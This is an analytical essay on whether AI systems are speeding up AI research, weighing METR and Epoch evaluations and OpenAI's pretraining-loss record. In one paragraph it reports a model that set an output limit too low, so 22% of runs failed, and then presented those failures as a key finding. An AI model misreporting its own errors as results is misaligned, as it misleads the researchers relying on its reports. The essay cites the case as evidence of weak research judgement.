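Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable models. Each step could be weak, and in particular, extra labour may achieve little without enough computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks Anthropic's progress counts against the most extreme version of this worry, because the company sped up even though its training compute didn't grow any faster than before. That progress doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. A deployment delay would also slow the loop, as it does in the model by Li, Gao and colleagues.

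Another possible limit is that some improvements work only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), also by Davidson, illustrates this with invented figures, in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Researchers with plenty of AI labour but no larger computers would never get the full benefit. Davidson expects this to cause only a small slowdown, but that depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress.

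All of this rests on evidence that outsiders mostly can't check. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Cotra hadn't seen the full version. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was a change that OpenAI had already gone through. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause, and Anthropic's speed-up was about the same size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, notes that OpenAI's speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI labour probably contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right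 about the rest of the year too, there is no speed-up left for Cotra's tenfold figure to explain.

### Research judgement

Neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's has a separate term for judgement. Davidson's "quality-adjusted labour" presumably includes it, but a single quantity for labour doesn't show the possibility that AI systems can do most of the work and still be unable to identify what is worth doing.

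Suppose AI systems can run experiments but need a core researcher to choose the experiments and assess the results. If each core researcher can direct 20 copies, a field with 300 core researchers can use 6,000 copies. Buying another 6,000 would add nothing until the core had grown, so output would again follow the human headcount of several years ago. The training delay would matter more than it does now, because each missing core researcher would leave 20 copies idle.

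Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

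In one pilot experiment, the model GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. Kuhn thought people need to be familiar with their instruments to recognise a real anomaly, and that familiarity also helps them notice when the set-up has caused an apparent one.

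In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to decide which of its results to pursue. A first-year student might have the same faults, but a supervisor can expect the student to outgrow them.

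Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent something new. They gave the agents a problem that human researchers had solved with a new training technique, described in a paper the agents had never seen, and let them use any method. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

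This is only one technique, and a single human researcher given the same problem might also have failed to match it. The Epoch tasks come from one small organisation. Both tests measure what models can do alone, whereas a company can pair them with experienced staff who reject the bad ideas. In mathematics, where a computer can check whether an attempt has worked, AI systems have produced ideas that experts had failed to find for decades. The contrast suggests that the models' main weakness is in deciding what to try and recognising what matters when they have no clear signal of success.

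The models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, with a newer model. A human newcomer's judgement doesn't improve that fast, and when a new model has better judgement, every copy has it at once.

### What explains the fall in pretraining loss

The best evidence that AI research itself has accelerated is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,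 seven times as fast.

These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster than before. Steady growth in computing power can't easily account for this improvement, because under the usual scaling laws each increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the last. Something else must have changed, and AI labour is one candidate. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, OpenAI says that its coding agent Codex contributed to insights about pretraining. But that contribution could have been large or small, and the loss also depends on everything else that went into the models, including people's ideas, data and computing power.

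The sevenfold figure also depends on an unusually slow period before the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw's explanation is that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare computing power. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

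If gw is right, much of the acceleration comes from a delay between ideas and results, because the researchers had their ideas in 2024 and 2025 and the results appeared in 2026. Averaging the fitted lines over the nine months after the change and the two years before it gives a fall of about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but people could more plausibly have produced it with more computing power and no help from AI.

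The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions another concern, that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into pieces.

Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would leave out much of AI research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers therefore made a lot of progress while the loss barely changed, and the sevenfold change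 overstates how much their work as a whole has sped up.

The timing makes AI labour a more likely explanation for the later part of the fall in loss than for its start. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents could complete 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% by October. The models that began the acceleration came out around March, so most of the research behind them was done when agents were weaker still. By October, agents could have supplied much more of the work. But they could have sped up pretraining by writing code and running experiments that people had chosen, so the loss figures are consistent with Epoch's finding that models have poor research judgement.
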